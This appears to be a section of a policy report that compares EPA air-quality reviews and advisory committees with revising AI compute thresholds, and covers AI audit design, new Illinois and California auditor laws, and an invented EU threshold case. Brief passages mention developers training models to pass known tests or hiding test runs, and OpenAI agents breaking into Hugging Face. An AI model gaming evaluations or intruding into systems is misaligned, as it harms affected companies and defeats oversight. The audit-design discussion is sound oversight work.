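A regulator could set up an advisory committee like the FDA's without requiring developers to obtain a licence. California's Department of Technology, for example, could publish its staff's analysis of the 10^26 threshold, invite developers to respond, and ask independent experts to vote on specific questions before it sends its recommendations to the Legislature. A public vote would make it harder for the Department to ignore the experts without the public noticing. But the Department cannot demand test results, so its committee would vote on much weaker evidence than the FDA's committees do.

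## EPA science advisers and the revision of air quality limits

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must review its national air quality limits every five years, with advice from a scientific committee. This is the closest older parallel to a scheduled review of an AI threshold. In 2024 EPA lowered the limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. The new limit has so far remained in place despite a change of president and EPA's own request that a court strike it down. But three administrations in a row have replaced most or all of the committee's members.

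### The five-year cycle

Fine particles are specks of soot and other matter less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to get deep into the lungs. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA must limit their concentration in outdoor air to a level that protects public health with "an adequate margin of safety". States must clean up areas that exceed the limit.

Congress added the five-year review in 1977. EPA staff first write an Integrated Science Assessment, which evaluates the research on a pollutant, and a policy assessment, which turns the findings into options for the limit. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee reviews these documents in public and recommends whether to change the limit. The EPA Administrator then publishes a proposal, takes comments and makes the final decision. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to national air rules, said in *Commonwealth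 of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026) that an Administrator who departs from the committee's advice in any important respect must explain why.

Under the U.S. Code (2018), the Administrator, who receives the committee's advice, also appoints its seven members. They must include a physician, a representative of the states' air pollution agencies and a member of the National Academy of Sciences. The law does not specify who must fill the other four seats.

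The duty to explain has sometimes changed the outcome. In 2006 the committee recommended a fine-particle limit of 13 to 14, but EPA kept the existing limit of 15. The committee had worked in the background for nearly 30 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards and Sound Science*, but it then sharply criticised EPA's decisions. In 2009 the D.C. Circuit sent the limit back to EPA because the agency had not adequately explained why 15 would protect public health. EPA lowered it to 12 in December 2012.

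EPA can also reject advice and survive a court challenge. In 2008 it set an ozone limit of 0.075 parts per million, above the committee's recommended range of 0.060 to 0.070. The D.C. Circuit upheld that limit in 2013, partly because the committee had not made clear whether its range came from the science or from its own view of how large the safety margin should be. An agency needs scientific reasons to reject a scientific finding, but it can reject a policy preference by explaining its own. The EU's General Court made a similar distinction in *Pfizer*. An AI panel would therefore make its advice harder to dismiss if it separated findings about what models can do from opinions about how much risk is acceptable.

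EPA may not consider compliance costs when it sets these limits, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2001. Costs matter only later, when states decide how to meet the limits. The rule excludes the kind of evidence that companies can supply most easily. Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires reviewers to ignore costs.

Even with costs left out, the health evidence alone cannot determine the limit, because researchers have found no concentration of fine particles below which harm stops. Training compute poses the same problem, since there is no known amount below which every model is harmless.

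### How 12 became 9

EPA kept the limit at 12 in December 2020, under President Trump, and lowered it to 9 in 2024, under President Biden. The table compares the two decisions, with all concentrations in micrograms per cubic metre.

| | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's advice | No consensus on whether to keep 12 | Unanimous that 12 was too high; a majority wanted 8 to 10, a minority 10 to 11 |
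| Figure that EPA emphasised | 13.5, the average of the mean concentrations in the studies | 9.3, the lowest mean concentration in a key American study |
| Decision | Keep 12 | Lower the limit to 9 |

The studies compare illness and death rates at different levels of pollution. Each study's evidence is usually strongest around its mean concentration. In 2020 the Administrator averaged these means and got 13.5. Since that was above the existing limit, he concluded that the studies did not justify a lower one. His successor set the limit slightly below the lowest mean instead.

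Averaging the results of several studies can hide the ones that matter most. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three studies find harm at mean concentrations of 9, 13 and 17. Their average is 13, so a limit of 12 looks cautious, even though one study found harm at 9. But a regulator who relies on the lowest mean gives a lot of weight to one study, which may be wrong.

New evidence also contributed to the change. The study with a mean of 9.3 came out after EPA's cut-off date for the 2020 decision, and other new studies did more to rule out alternative explanations for the illnesses and deaths. One of the two people who served on the committee for both reviews supported a limit of 12 in the first but found it inadequate in the second.

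That person's change of mind suggests that new evidence mattered, but the choice of advisers mattered too. Seven people cannot cover every relevant field, so EPA had traditionally appointed a larger panel of specialists to help the committee. It disbanded the fine-particle panel in October 2018. The former members met on their own a year later and recommended a limit of 8 to 10, the same range the official committee's majority later chose. They did so before the new studies came out, so a different group of advisers might well have recommended a lower limit in 2020.

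Industry groups argued that EPA's reasoning in 2024 supported 10 better than 9. EPA checks compliance at the most polluted monitors, while a study's mean reflects pollution across a wider population. EPA had therefore calculated that a limit 15 to 18% above a study's mean would generally keep people's exposure below that mean. For a mean of 9.3, that limit would be 10.7 to 11. The Administrator chose 9 to protect people in the most polluted places as well, and the D.C. Circuit accepted this reason.

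### The attempt to remove the new limit

After President Trump returned to office in 2025, EPA first said it would start a new rulemaking to replace the limit. In November it asked the D.C. Circuit to strike the limit down instead. Mitchell Williams' *Clean Air Act US Court of Appeals Addresses EPA Motion for Vacatur* quotes the agency, which "confesses error" for tightening the limit without a thorough review. If the court had agreed, the limit would have returned to 12 without a new science assessment, committee advice or public comments.

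The court unanimously refused on 26 June 2026. EPA had updated its 2019 science assessment with a supplement in 2022 rather than starting again, and the judges held that this was enough for a revision outside the five-year cycle. They wrote that making EPA review other studies that were unlikely to affect the limit "could delay but not improve the result".

This flexibility also helps officials who want weaker limits. A lawyer quoted by the law firm Bracewell (2026) pointed out that the current EPA can now also reopen the fine-particle limit without a thorough review. The agency would still have to publish a proposal and justify a higher limit with evidence.

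Winning in court did not put the limit into practice, because EPA first has to identify the areas that exceed it. EPA missed the 7 February 2026 deadline for doing so. In July a federal court in California ordered it to do it by 6 February 2027, according to *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group.

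This step matters in Pittsburgh, where the surrounding county met the old limit of 12 only recently and one monitor near a steel company's coke works averages 11.6, according to The Allegheny Front's *What a court ruling on upholding a Biden-era air quality standard means* (2026). EPA estimated in 2024 that the new limit would save 4,500 lives a year nationwide and bring $77 in health benefits for every dollar of compliance costs, but it could not use this comparison to choose the limit.

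A group of states and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce have asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling. In its petition, *Chamber v. EPA*, the Chamber argues that EPA should be able to consider costs when it decides whether to reopen a limit. The limit of 9 still stood on 17 November, according to *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026).

### Who may advise EPA

In October 2017 EPA Administrator Scott Pruitt barred anyone holding an EPA research grant from serving on the agency's advisory committees. He said that members of three committees had received about $77 million in such grants over three years, and that this threatened their independence. The directive exempted state, tribal and local government agencies. Scientists funded by the industries that EPA regulates could still serve under the ordinary ethics rules.

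Pruitt's concern had some basis, since a scientist who depends on an agency for money may hesitate to contradict it. A scientist who depends on an oil company has at least as much reason to be cautious, but the directive addressed only agency funding. It also excluded many of the leading air pollution researchers, because EPA is a major funder of their field. A similar European rule would exclude many of the publicly funded academics that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' proposal for the EU's AI panel relies on.

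Two courts ruled against the directive in 2020. In February a federal judge in New York found that EPA had given no reasoned explanation for it. In April the D.C. Circuit also found that the agency had failed to explain why it was abandoning its previous policy, under which grant holders could serve. EPA gave up the directive that June. The committee had delivered its split advice on fine particles before the rulings, so they did not affect who gave it.

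In March 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's EPA Administrator, dismissed all members of the air committee and of the Science Advisory Board, which advises EPA on research more broadly. He said he wanted to restore scientific integrity after the directive and the loss of the specialist panels, and he invited the dismissed members to reapply. One of them, the statistician Stanley Young, sued, arguing among other things that the new air committee had no member from industry and so lacked the fair balance that federal law requires. A federal judge ruled against him in 2022.

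The second Trump administration dismissed both committees again in January 2025, saying it wanted to reverse their politicisation under President Biden. The two administrations gave similar reasons for removing each other's advisers. A legal ban on politically motivated dismissals would be hard to enforce, because each side can say its own dismissals reverse earlier politicisation.

EPA took more than a year to begin refilling the air committee. *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (May 2026), an article by the law firm Foley Hoag, mentions reports that Tony Cox had returned as chair and that the Science Advisory Board had entirely new members. Cox, a risk consultant, chaired the air committee from 2017 until Regan dismissed him, and has long questioned whether studies show that fine particles at current levels cause deaths.

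EPA can also stop a committee from giving advice by leaving its seats empty. The terms of the members of EPA's children's health advisory committee (CHPAC) ended in February 2026. By September, when former members wrote to the Administrator about the committee, EPA had appointed no successors and the committee had not met for over a year (Former CHPAC members, 2026).

The Foley Hoag article suggests why administrations replace members of the air committee. Its author had previously called agreement with the committee "both a necessary and sufficient condition to surviving judicial review". The 2013 ozone ruling shows that agreement is not strictly necessary, but it clearly helps in court. Administrators must explain departures from the committee's advice, so they have a reason to appoint advisers who will not disagree. The article adds that repeated replacements may eventually lead judges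 to give the committee's advice less weight.

### Private contacts before a proposal

Companies have usually spoken to officials before a formal review begins. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, measured these communications for 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants from industries such as boat building and coke production. They counted every contact recorded in EPA's files, from phone calls to meetings, including those from the years before EPA published each proposal.

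Before proposing a rule, EPA had an average of 84 informal contacts with industry, nine with state regulators, and 0.7 with public interest groups. Companies also sent an average of 86 written communications per rule in connection with EPA's formal requests for information. Wagner and colleagues write that industry had at least 170 times as many informal contacts as public interest groups, but their averages give a ratio of 120. The 170 may be a mistake, since it is also the sum of industry's 84 informal contacts and 86 written communications.

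Public comments were less lopsided, but industry still sent 81% of them. Public interest groups sent 4% and commented on fewer than half of the rules. EPA then made an average of about 13 significant changes to each proposal, and 83% of those changes weakened the rules.

That last figure should be read with caution because the researchers did not measure how much each change mattered. EPA seldom named the commenters, so the researchers assumed that weakening changes came from industry. Their student coders also disagreed quite often about how to classify some changes. The contact counts are more reliable, although EPA did not have to record contacts before a proposal and probably missed some.

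Early contact can shape a proposal in ways that comparing drafts later would not reveal. Wagner and colleagues quote a corporate official whose team spent about nine months writing its own version of a regulation, with an explanation and technical data. The company gave EPA the 300-page document before the agency had really begun work, and the official thought it had "a tremendous impact".

The toxics rules resemble AI thresholds more closely than the fine-particle limit does in their dependence on company data. University researchers can study fine particles using public air monitors and health records, so industry does not control the main evidence. For toxic pollutants, EPA must base its limits on the best-performing plants. Existing plants have to do at least as well as the average of the best 12%, which EPA cannot calculate without data from the companies. Regulators would also need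 company data to set a compute threshold meant to catch the top 10 to 20 models. Because officials could not start without the companies, the companies would have a reason to contact them early even if nobody intended improper influence.

### Whether a five-year cycle could work for compute

EPA has often missed the five-year deadline. It completed reviews of the fine-particle limit in 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020. The next was due by the end of 2025, but EPA does not appear to have finished it, and the agency had no air committee for most of that year. A legal deadline still lets outsiders ask a court to order action, as they did over the areas that exceed the new limit. The AI Act sets no such deadline for its 10^25 FLOP threshold. California's Department of Technology has a yearly deadline, but can meet it without any change to the threshold.

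The public science assessments are useful even when officials disagree about what to do, because anyone can see that the 2020 decision relied on 13.5 and the 2024 decision on 9.3, and can argue about which figure was the better guide. An equivalent document for AI would show how capable models are at different amounts of training compute and how many models each proposed threshold would cover.

The Clean Air Act also makes it harder to avoid expert advice. Its committee has to make recommendations in every review, while the European Commission can revise its threshold without asking the scientific panel for an opinion. A similar requirement in the AI Act would give the Commission advice to follow or answer in every revision, provided it kept the panel's seats filled.

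Five years between reviews is much too long for the compute figure itself. If the largest training runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year, they would be about 1,000 to 3,000 times bigger by the next review. Starting a revision early would not solve this, because revisions are also slow. EPA took about two years and eight months from reopening the fine-particle limit in June 2021 to issuing the new one, and training runs would grow roughly 40- to 70-fold in that time.

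The comparison also fails at a more basic level, because a compute threshold goes out of date even if nobody learns anything new, as developers keep training larger models and improving their algorithms. An old air quality limit stays about as protective as it was, since human lungs barely change between reviews, and new studies mainly show whether the limit was right.

A five-year cycle could still work for the questions behind the threshold, such as whether it should follow the most advanced models or a fixed level of capability, and which computations should count. These questions change more slowly and involve most of the policy judgment. The regulator could settle them in a full review with a public science document, then apply the method to new data every six or twelve months. For example, if the method were designed to cover about 15 models, officials would only have to update the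 list of models and publish their calculation.

Replacing the advisers between reviews would then have less effect on the threshold, since the method would stay the same. But a bad method could produce wrong thresholds for five years, so the regulator would also need the power to reopen it early. The Clean Air Act lets EPA reopen its limits early, and the June 2026 ruling shows that an agency can do so without repeating the whole scientific review.

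## Safeguards against industry dominance

Researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed many ways to stop companies from dominating decisions such as how to revise an AI threshold, but no AI law combines more than a few of them. Three American laws signed in 2026 should produce new evidence about AI companies. But all three let a company choose and pay its own auditor, so regulators would still need to check the auditors' work.

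### Theories of preventing capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where industry influence makes the regulation worse but leaves it doing more good than harm. Weak capture calls for repairing the regulation rather than abolishing it. In the same book, Nolan McCarty argues that regulation of complex subjects is especially vulnerable to capture, because regulators who lack expertise come to depend on the firms they regulate.

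In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that cooperation between regulators and firms produces better results but also makes it easier for firms to capture the regulator. They therefore proposed adding a public-interest group as a third party, with access to all the regulator's information, a seat at negotiations, and the same right as the regulator to take a firm to court. Other groups should be able to compete for its place, because firms could capture it too.

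### Meetings and data

A public docket is a file of the documents behind a decision. Companies do much of their lobbying before a regulator opens one, as EPA's rules on toxic pollutants showed, so the docket should include a log of earlier meetings and any papers companies handed over. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommended in 2014 that agencies disclose private contacts about proposed rules, but advised against restricting contacts made before a proposal. A log requires little beyond staff time, though companies may speak less freely if their meetings are recorded. They can also lobby officials whose meetings the log doesn't cover. Microsoft sent its 2025 request for a higher EU threshold to a German ministry, so a log of the European Commission's meetings would not have included it.

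Requiring companies to submit data makes it harder for them to offer only the evidence that suits them. The AI Office can already fine providers for misleading answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes that auditors treat missing evidence as unfavourable when a company refuses access without good reason. It also proposes sampling the company's logs, comparing its total computing with the training runs it has declared, and rewarding employees who report concealment. Some of its 48 authors work for METR and other organisations that evaluate models, so they have a professional interest in more auditing. Erben and colleagues also discuss monitoring large computing clusters to find undeclared training runs.

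A company can still avoid an unfavourable result by never running the test. The regulator therefore has to specify the tests it wants, which raises costs for every developer.

### Independent reviewers and their methods

Reviewers can check a company's data only if they can see the model and the records behind it. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure test environments that the developer cannot observe, since a developer that knew the tests could train its next model to pass them. For sensitive documents, they cite the "clean teams" used in company mergers, which read confidential papers but take no part in decisions the papers could influence. OpenMined has worked with Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute to try out software that protects both the model and the test, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Reviewers also have to confirm that the model they test matches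 the one the developer sells, since the developer could submit a weaker version.

Audits with deeper access cost more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit lasting a few weeks or months and relying heavily on the company's word would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A longer audit that could detect cherry-picked test results would cost $1 million or more. Finding undisclosed training runs would require continuous access at several million dollars a year, which they consider very difficult today.

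If the data have to stay secret, the regulator can still publish its method, including how it chose the models, counted their compute and weighted the tests. Brundage and colleagues propose standard audit reports with redacted versions for the public. Outsiders could then spot bias, such as a sample that left out the most capable models. But publishing the test questions would help developers prepare for them, so the regulator should release them only after it has stopped using them. Companies may also label too much as a trade secret, so someone else should be able to overrule them.

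### Public-interest groups and conflicts of interest

Public-interest groups need money to use the rights that Ayres and Braithwaite would give them. Under Proposition 103, which California voters approved in 1988, a consumer group can challenge an insurer's request for higher prices and recover its costs from the insurer if the group makes a substantial contribution to the decision. An AI regulator could pay a group's experts in the same way, but the experts would also need access to confidential data.

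Most of the Californian money has gone to one organisation, Consumer Watchdog, whose founder wrote the ballot measure. This shows why Ayres and Braithwaite wanted competition for the role. AI companies could also fund a friendly group to apply, as drug makers have funded patient organisations, so applicants should have to disclose their donors.

Reviewers and advisers need to declare their interests too. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry. Cooling-off periods make it harder for a company to reward a favourable report with a job, but they do not stop it from funding the reviewer's institute or hiring a colleague.

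### Expert advice, review dates and automatic rules

Requiring a regulator to explain any departure from expert advice, as EPA must, would impose little burden and make inconvenient findings harder to ignore. Companies could still weaken this safeguard by influencing who sits on the expert committee or by persuading the regulator not to ask for advice. To prevent the latter, the law should also require a committee opinion in every review.

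Fixed review dates prevent indefinite delay, but companies can time their disclosures around them. Requiring companies to update their submitted data until the decision would make this harder. Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic audits with extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents. Thresholds could similarly have emergency reviews between the fixed dates. These should require a specific trigger, such as independent confirmation of a dangerous capability in a model below the threshold. Otherwise, companies could call every unwelcome duty an emergency.

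If a threshold stays unchanged when the regulator misses a review deadline, companies that prefer the current threshold have a reason to answer the regulator's questions slowly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies a similar weakness in a proposed framework for compulsory testing by CAISI, under which developers could release a model if CAISI did not finish in time.

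An automatic rule, like the dynamic threshold that Erben and colleagues considered, saves time and leaves companies fewer chances to lobby, but one company's announcement can move it. A rule based on the median run is harder to move. Suppose the ten largest training runs used 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold set at either a tenth of the largest run or a quarter of the median would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If a company then announced a run of 10^27 FLOP, the threshold based on the largest run would double to 10^26, while the one based on the median would rise only to 6.25 × 10^25. Using verified figures would make manipulation harder still.

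Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as AI whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. They acknowledge that rules based on time can also go wrong, since a sudden change in the pace of progress could greatly alter how many models such a rule covers. An automatic rule therefore needs limits on how far the number can move before officials have to review it.

### New auditors in California and Illinois

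Illinois will require the most from companies. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require developers above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its safety and transparency duties, and can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. But the developer may restrict copying and note-taking, and the state receives only a redacted report. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. The developer must describe and justify its redactions, but officials cannot easily check the justification without seeing the redacted text.

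California's AB 1405 requires auditors who check compliance with state AI law to register from 2029. The law bars former employees of a company from auditing work they had material responsibility for there in the previous 12 months, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). It also bars auditors from seeking a job with the company during the audit. Earlier drafts would have banned them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but the final law lets them negotiate for one as soon as the audit ends. Industry associations opposed the bill at an earlier stage, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, though this does not show that they caused the change.

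SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, creates a voluntary system in which the state designates organisations to assess AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state must develop the criteria by January 2028 with help from working groups. These groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the law does not guarantee consumer groups a place. Companies could therefore help write the standards for their own assessors. They also have reason to want favourable assessments, because courts can consider an audit in a lawsuit over harm, although the audit does not settle the case.

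Senator Jerry McNerney's office says the law carries out a main recommendation of the governor's expert report. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a non-profit promoting independent verification, as the bill's source. One of Brundage's co-authors works at Fathom, so the paper and the law are not entirely separate endorsements of such verification.

In September 2026 Anthropic also promised to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, these are outside teams with desks, badges, company laptops and nearly the same access as internal risk staff, and they may publish what they find. They could see unreleased models and internal use, which outsiders know least about. But the companies could easily withdraw a voluntary promise, and Constantin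 does not report how the evaluators would be chosen or paid. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed that frontier developers publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

| | Who pays | Main independence rules | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, regardless of the result | No financial interest between auditor and developer | The public and the state, with redactions |
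| California AB 1405 | Usually the audited company; registration fees pay for the register | 12-month bar for some former employees; no job talks during an audit | The audited company |
| California SB 813 | Assessed companies may pay market rates, regardless of the result | The state must consider conflicts and independence from the assessed company | The state gets a yearly summary of methods |
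| Embedded evaluators | No terms reported | No legal rules | Anyone, if the evaluators publish |

Auditors who can't be paid by results still have an interest in being hired again. The best evidence comes from an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013. Normally, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. AI auditors have much the same incentives, although AI risk is harder to measure than pollution.

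Brundage and colleagues discuss having insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy pay evaluators, but don't recommend one. Even evaluators who refuse fees may need expensive help from the company they are evaluating. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on McNerney's website. The model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the attack.

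None of these arrangements will directly show whether a threshold is right. Illinois audits cover only developers already above 10^26 FLOP and mainly test whether those developers follow the rules. The audits could still reveal unreliable test results. From 2029, the state's emergency management agency must also report every year on any changes it recommends to the law.

### A request to raise the EU threshold

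Suppose that Norda, an invented developer, wants the EU to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, and that 40 models, including three of Norda's, fall between the two. The AI Act gives companies no right to start a revision, so the Commission would have to agree to open a proceeding. With the safeguards in place, the proceeding might run as follows.

| Month | What happens | Who files it | What becomes public |
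|---|---|---|---|
| January | Log of Norda's meetings, with its slides | AI Office | Everything |
| February | Request, compliance costs and results of 12 tests | Norda | Everything except trade secrets |
| March | Compute figures and a signed list of all capability tests | Developers of the 40 models and the leading developers | Totals |
| April to June | Repeat tests and checks of company records | Independent reviewers | Methods and totals |
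| July | Comments on the evidence | Companies and a publicly funded consumer group | Everything except trade secrets |
| August | Opinion on the models' capabilities | Scientific panel | Opinion and members' interests |
| September | Decision and written answer to the panel | Commission | Everything |
| October to December | Any objection | Parliament or Council | Everything |

In March Norda signs a list of the 12 tests it used in its request. In April a reviewer visits its offices and finds 20 test runs in its computing log. The reviewer picks five at random and compares them with the signed list. Eight of the 20 runs are missing from the list, so there is a 95% chance that the five include at least one missing run. The missing runs include hacking tests in which a Norda model nearly matched the leaders. The AI Office asks for an explanation and can fine Norda if the company knowingly or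 carelessly left the runs out.

If Norda had hidden only one test, a sample of five would have had a 25% chance of finding it. Norda could also have paid a contractor to run sensitive tests on other computers. The reviewers therefore run their own tests on 20 of the 40 models, chosen at random, and find that three have high-impact capabilities. The best estimate for all 40 is six, with a plausible range of three to 12.

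In July, the consumer group's expert reads the confidential file. In its public comment, the group argues that Norda inflated its compliance costs by including tests it would have run anyway. A leading developer opposes the higher threshold and discloses in its declaration that it has no models in the range but several competitors do. Norda can correct factual errors in the reviewers' findings but cannot change their conclusions.

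The panel reports a range of three to 12 capable models and says that the AI Office could designate them quickly once it had found them. If there are six, keeping the threshold at 10^25 would cover all six, but also 34 models unnecessarily. That is worthwhile if missing a capable model is more than 5.7 times as bad as covering a model unnecessarily. The Commission could instead designate the three capable models it knows about and raise the threshold, but the 20 untested models probably include about three more. Testing those 20 before raising the threshold would be safer.

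### Delay, cost, leaks and lost experts

Norda's proceeding takes about 11 months from request to final approval. At the usual growth estimate, the largest training runs would be 3.6 to 4.4 times bigger by then, so a threshold based on February's data would be too low to pick out the same group of leading models. The Commission could reduce this problem by approving a formula instead of a number and updating the data just before its decision. Delay is more dangerous when the evidence supports a lower threshold, but the Commission could designate risky models individually in the meantime.

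At Brundage and colleagues' lowest rates, auditing the 20 sampled models would cost $6 million to $12 million, roughly CAISI's entire annual budget. If 20 developers split $12 million equally, each would owe $600,000, which OpenAI would hardly notice but a start-up might struggle to pay. A levy based on revenue would be fairer. A regulator with less money could test fewer models, but its estimate would be less certain.

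Leaks could do more harm than high costs. Detailed results of hacking or biological tests could help attackers, and reviewers who work for several developers could accidentally pass on trade secrets. Splitting a file among several reviewers limits what any one of them can leak but makes it harder for them to notice patterns. Illinois's restrictions on notes and copies reduce the risk of leaks but weaken the evidence, because an auditor without copies may be unable to defend a finding that the company disputes. A better compromise would be for the company to keep the originals, under a duty not to alter them, and for the regulator to have a right to inspect them.

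People who report a company's omissions also need protection. In the EU, companies can usually see much of the evidence against them before a decision, which can expose the people who supplied it. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) supports the proposed safeguards for this access but asks for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information. The draft regulation concerns AI systems rather than general-purpose models, but an employee who reported Norda's missing tests would face the same risk.

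Strict conflict-of-interest rules could also leave too few reviewers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations specialising in independent safety evaluation employ only a few hundred people who work specifically on frontier AI. Many have worked with the companies whose evidence they would check. A one-year ban on reviewing a former employer's models would still let most of them review other developers. For work on a threshold, which affects every developer, the regulator could apply the strictest rules only to those who choose the sample and write the conclusions. It could also pay reviewers during a cooling-off period, which would cost more but reduce their financial sacrifice.
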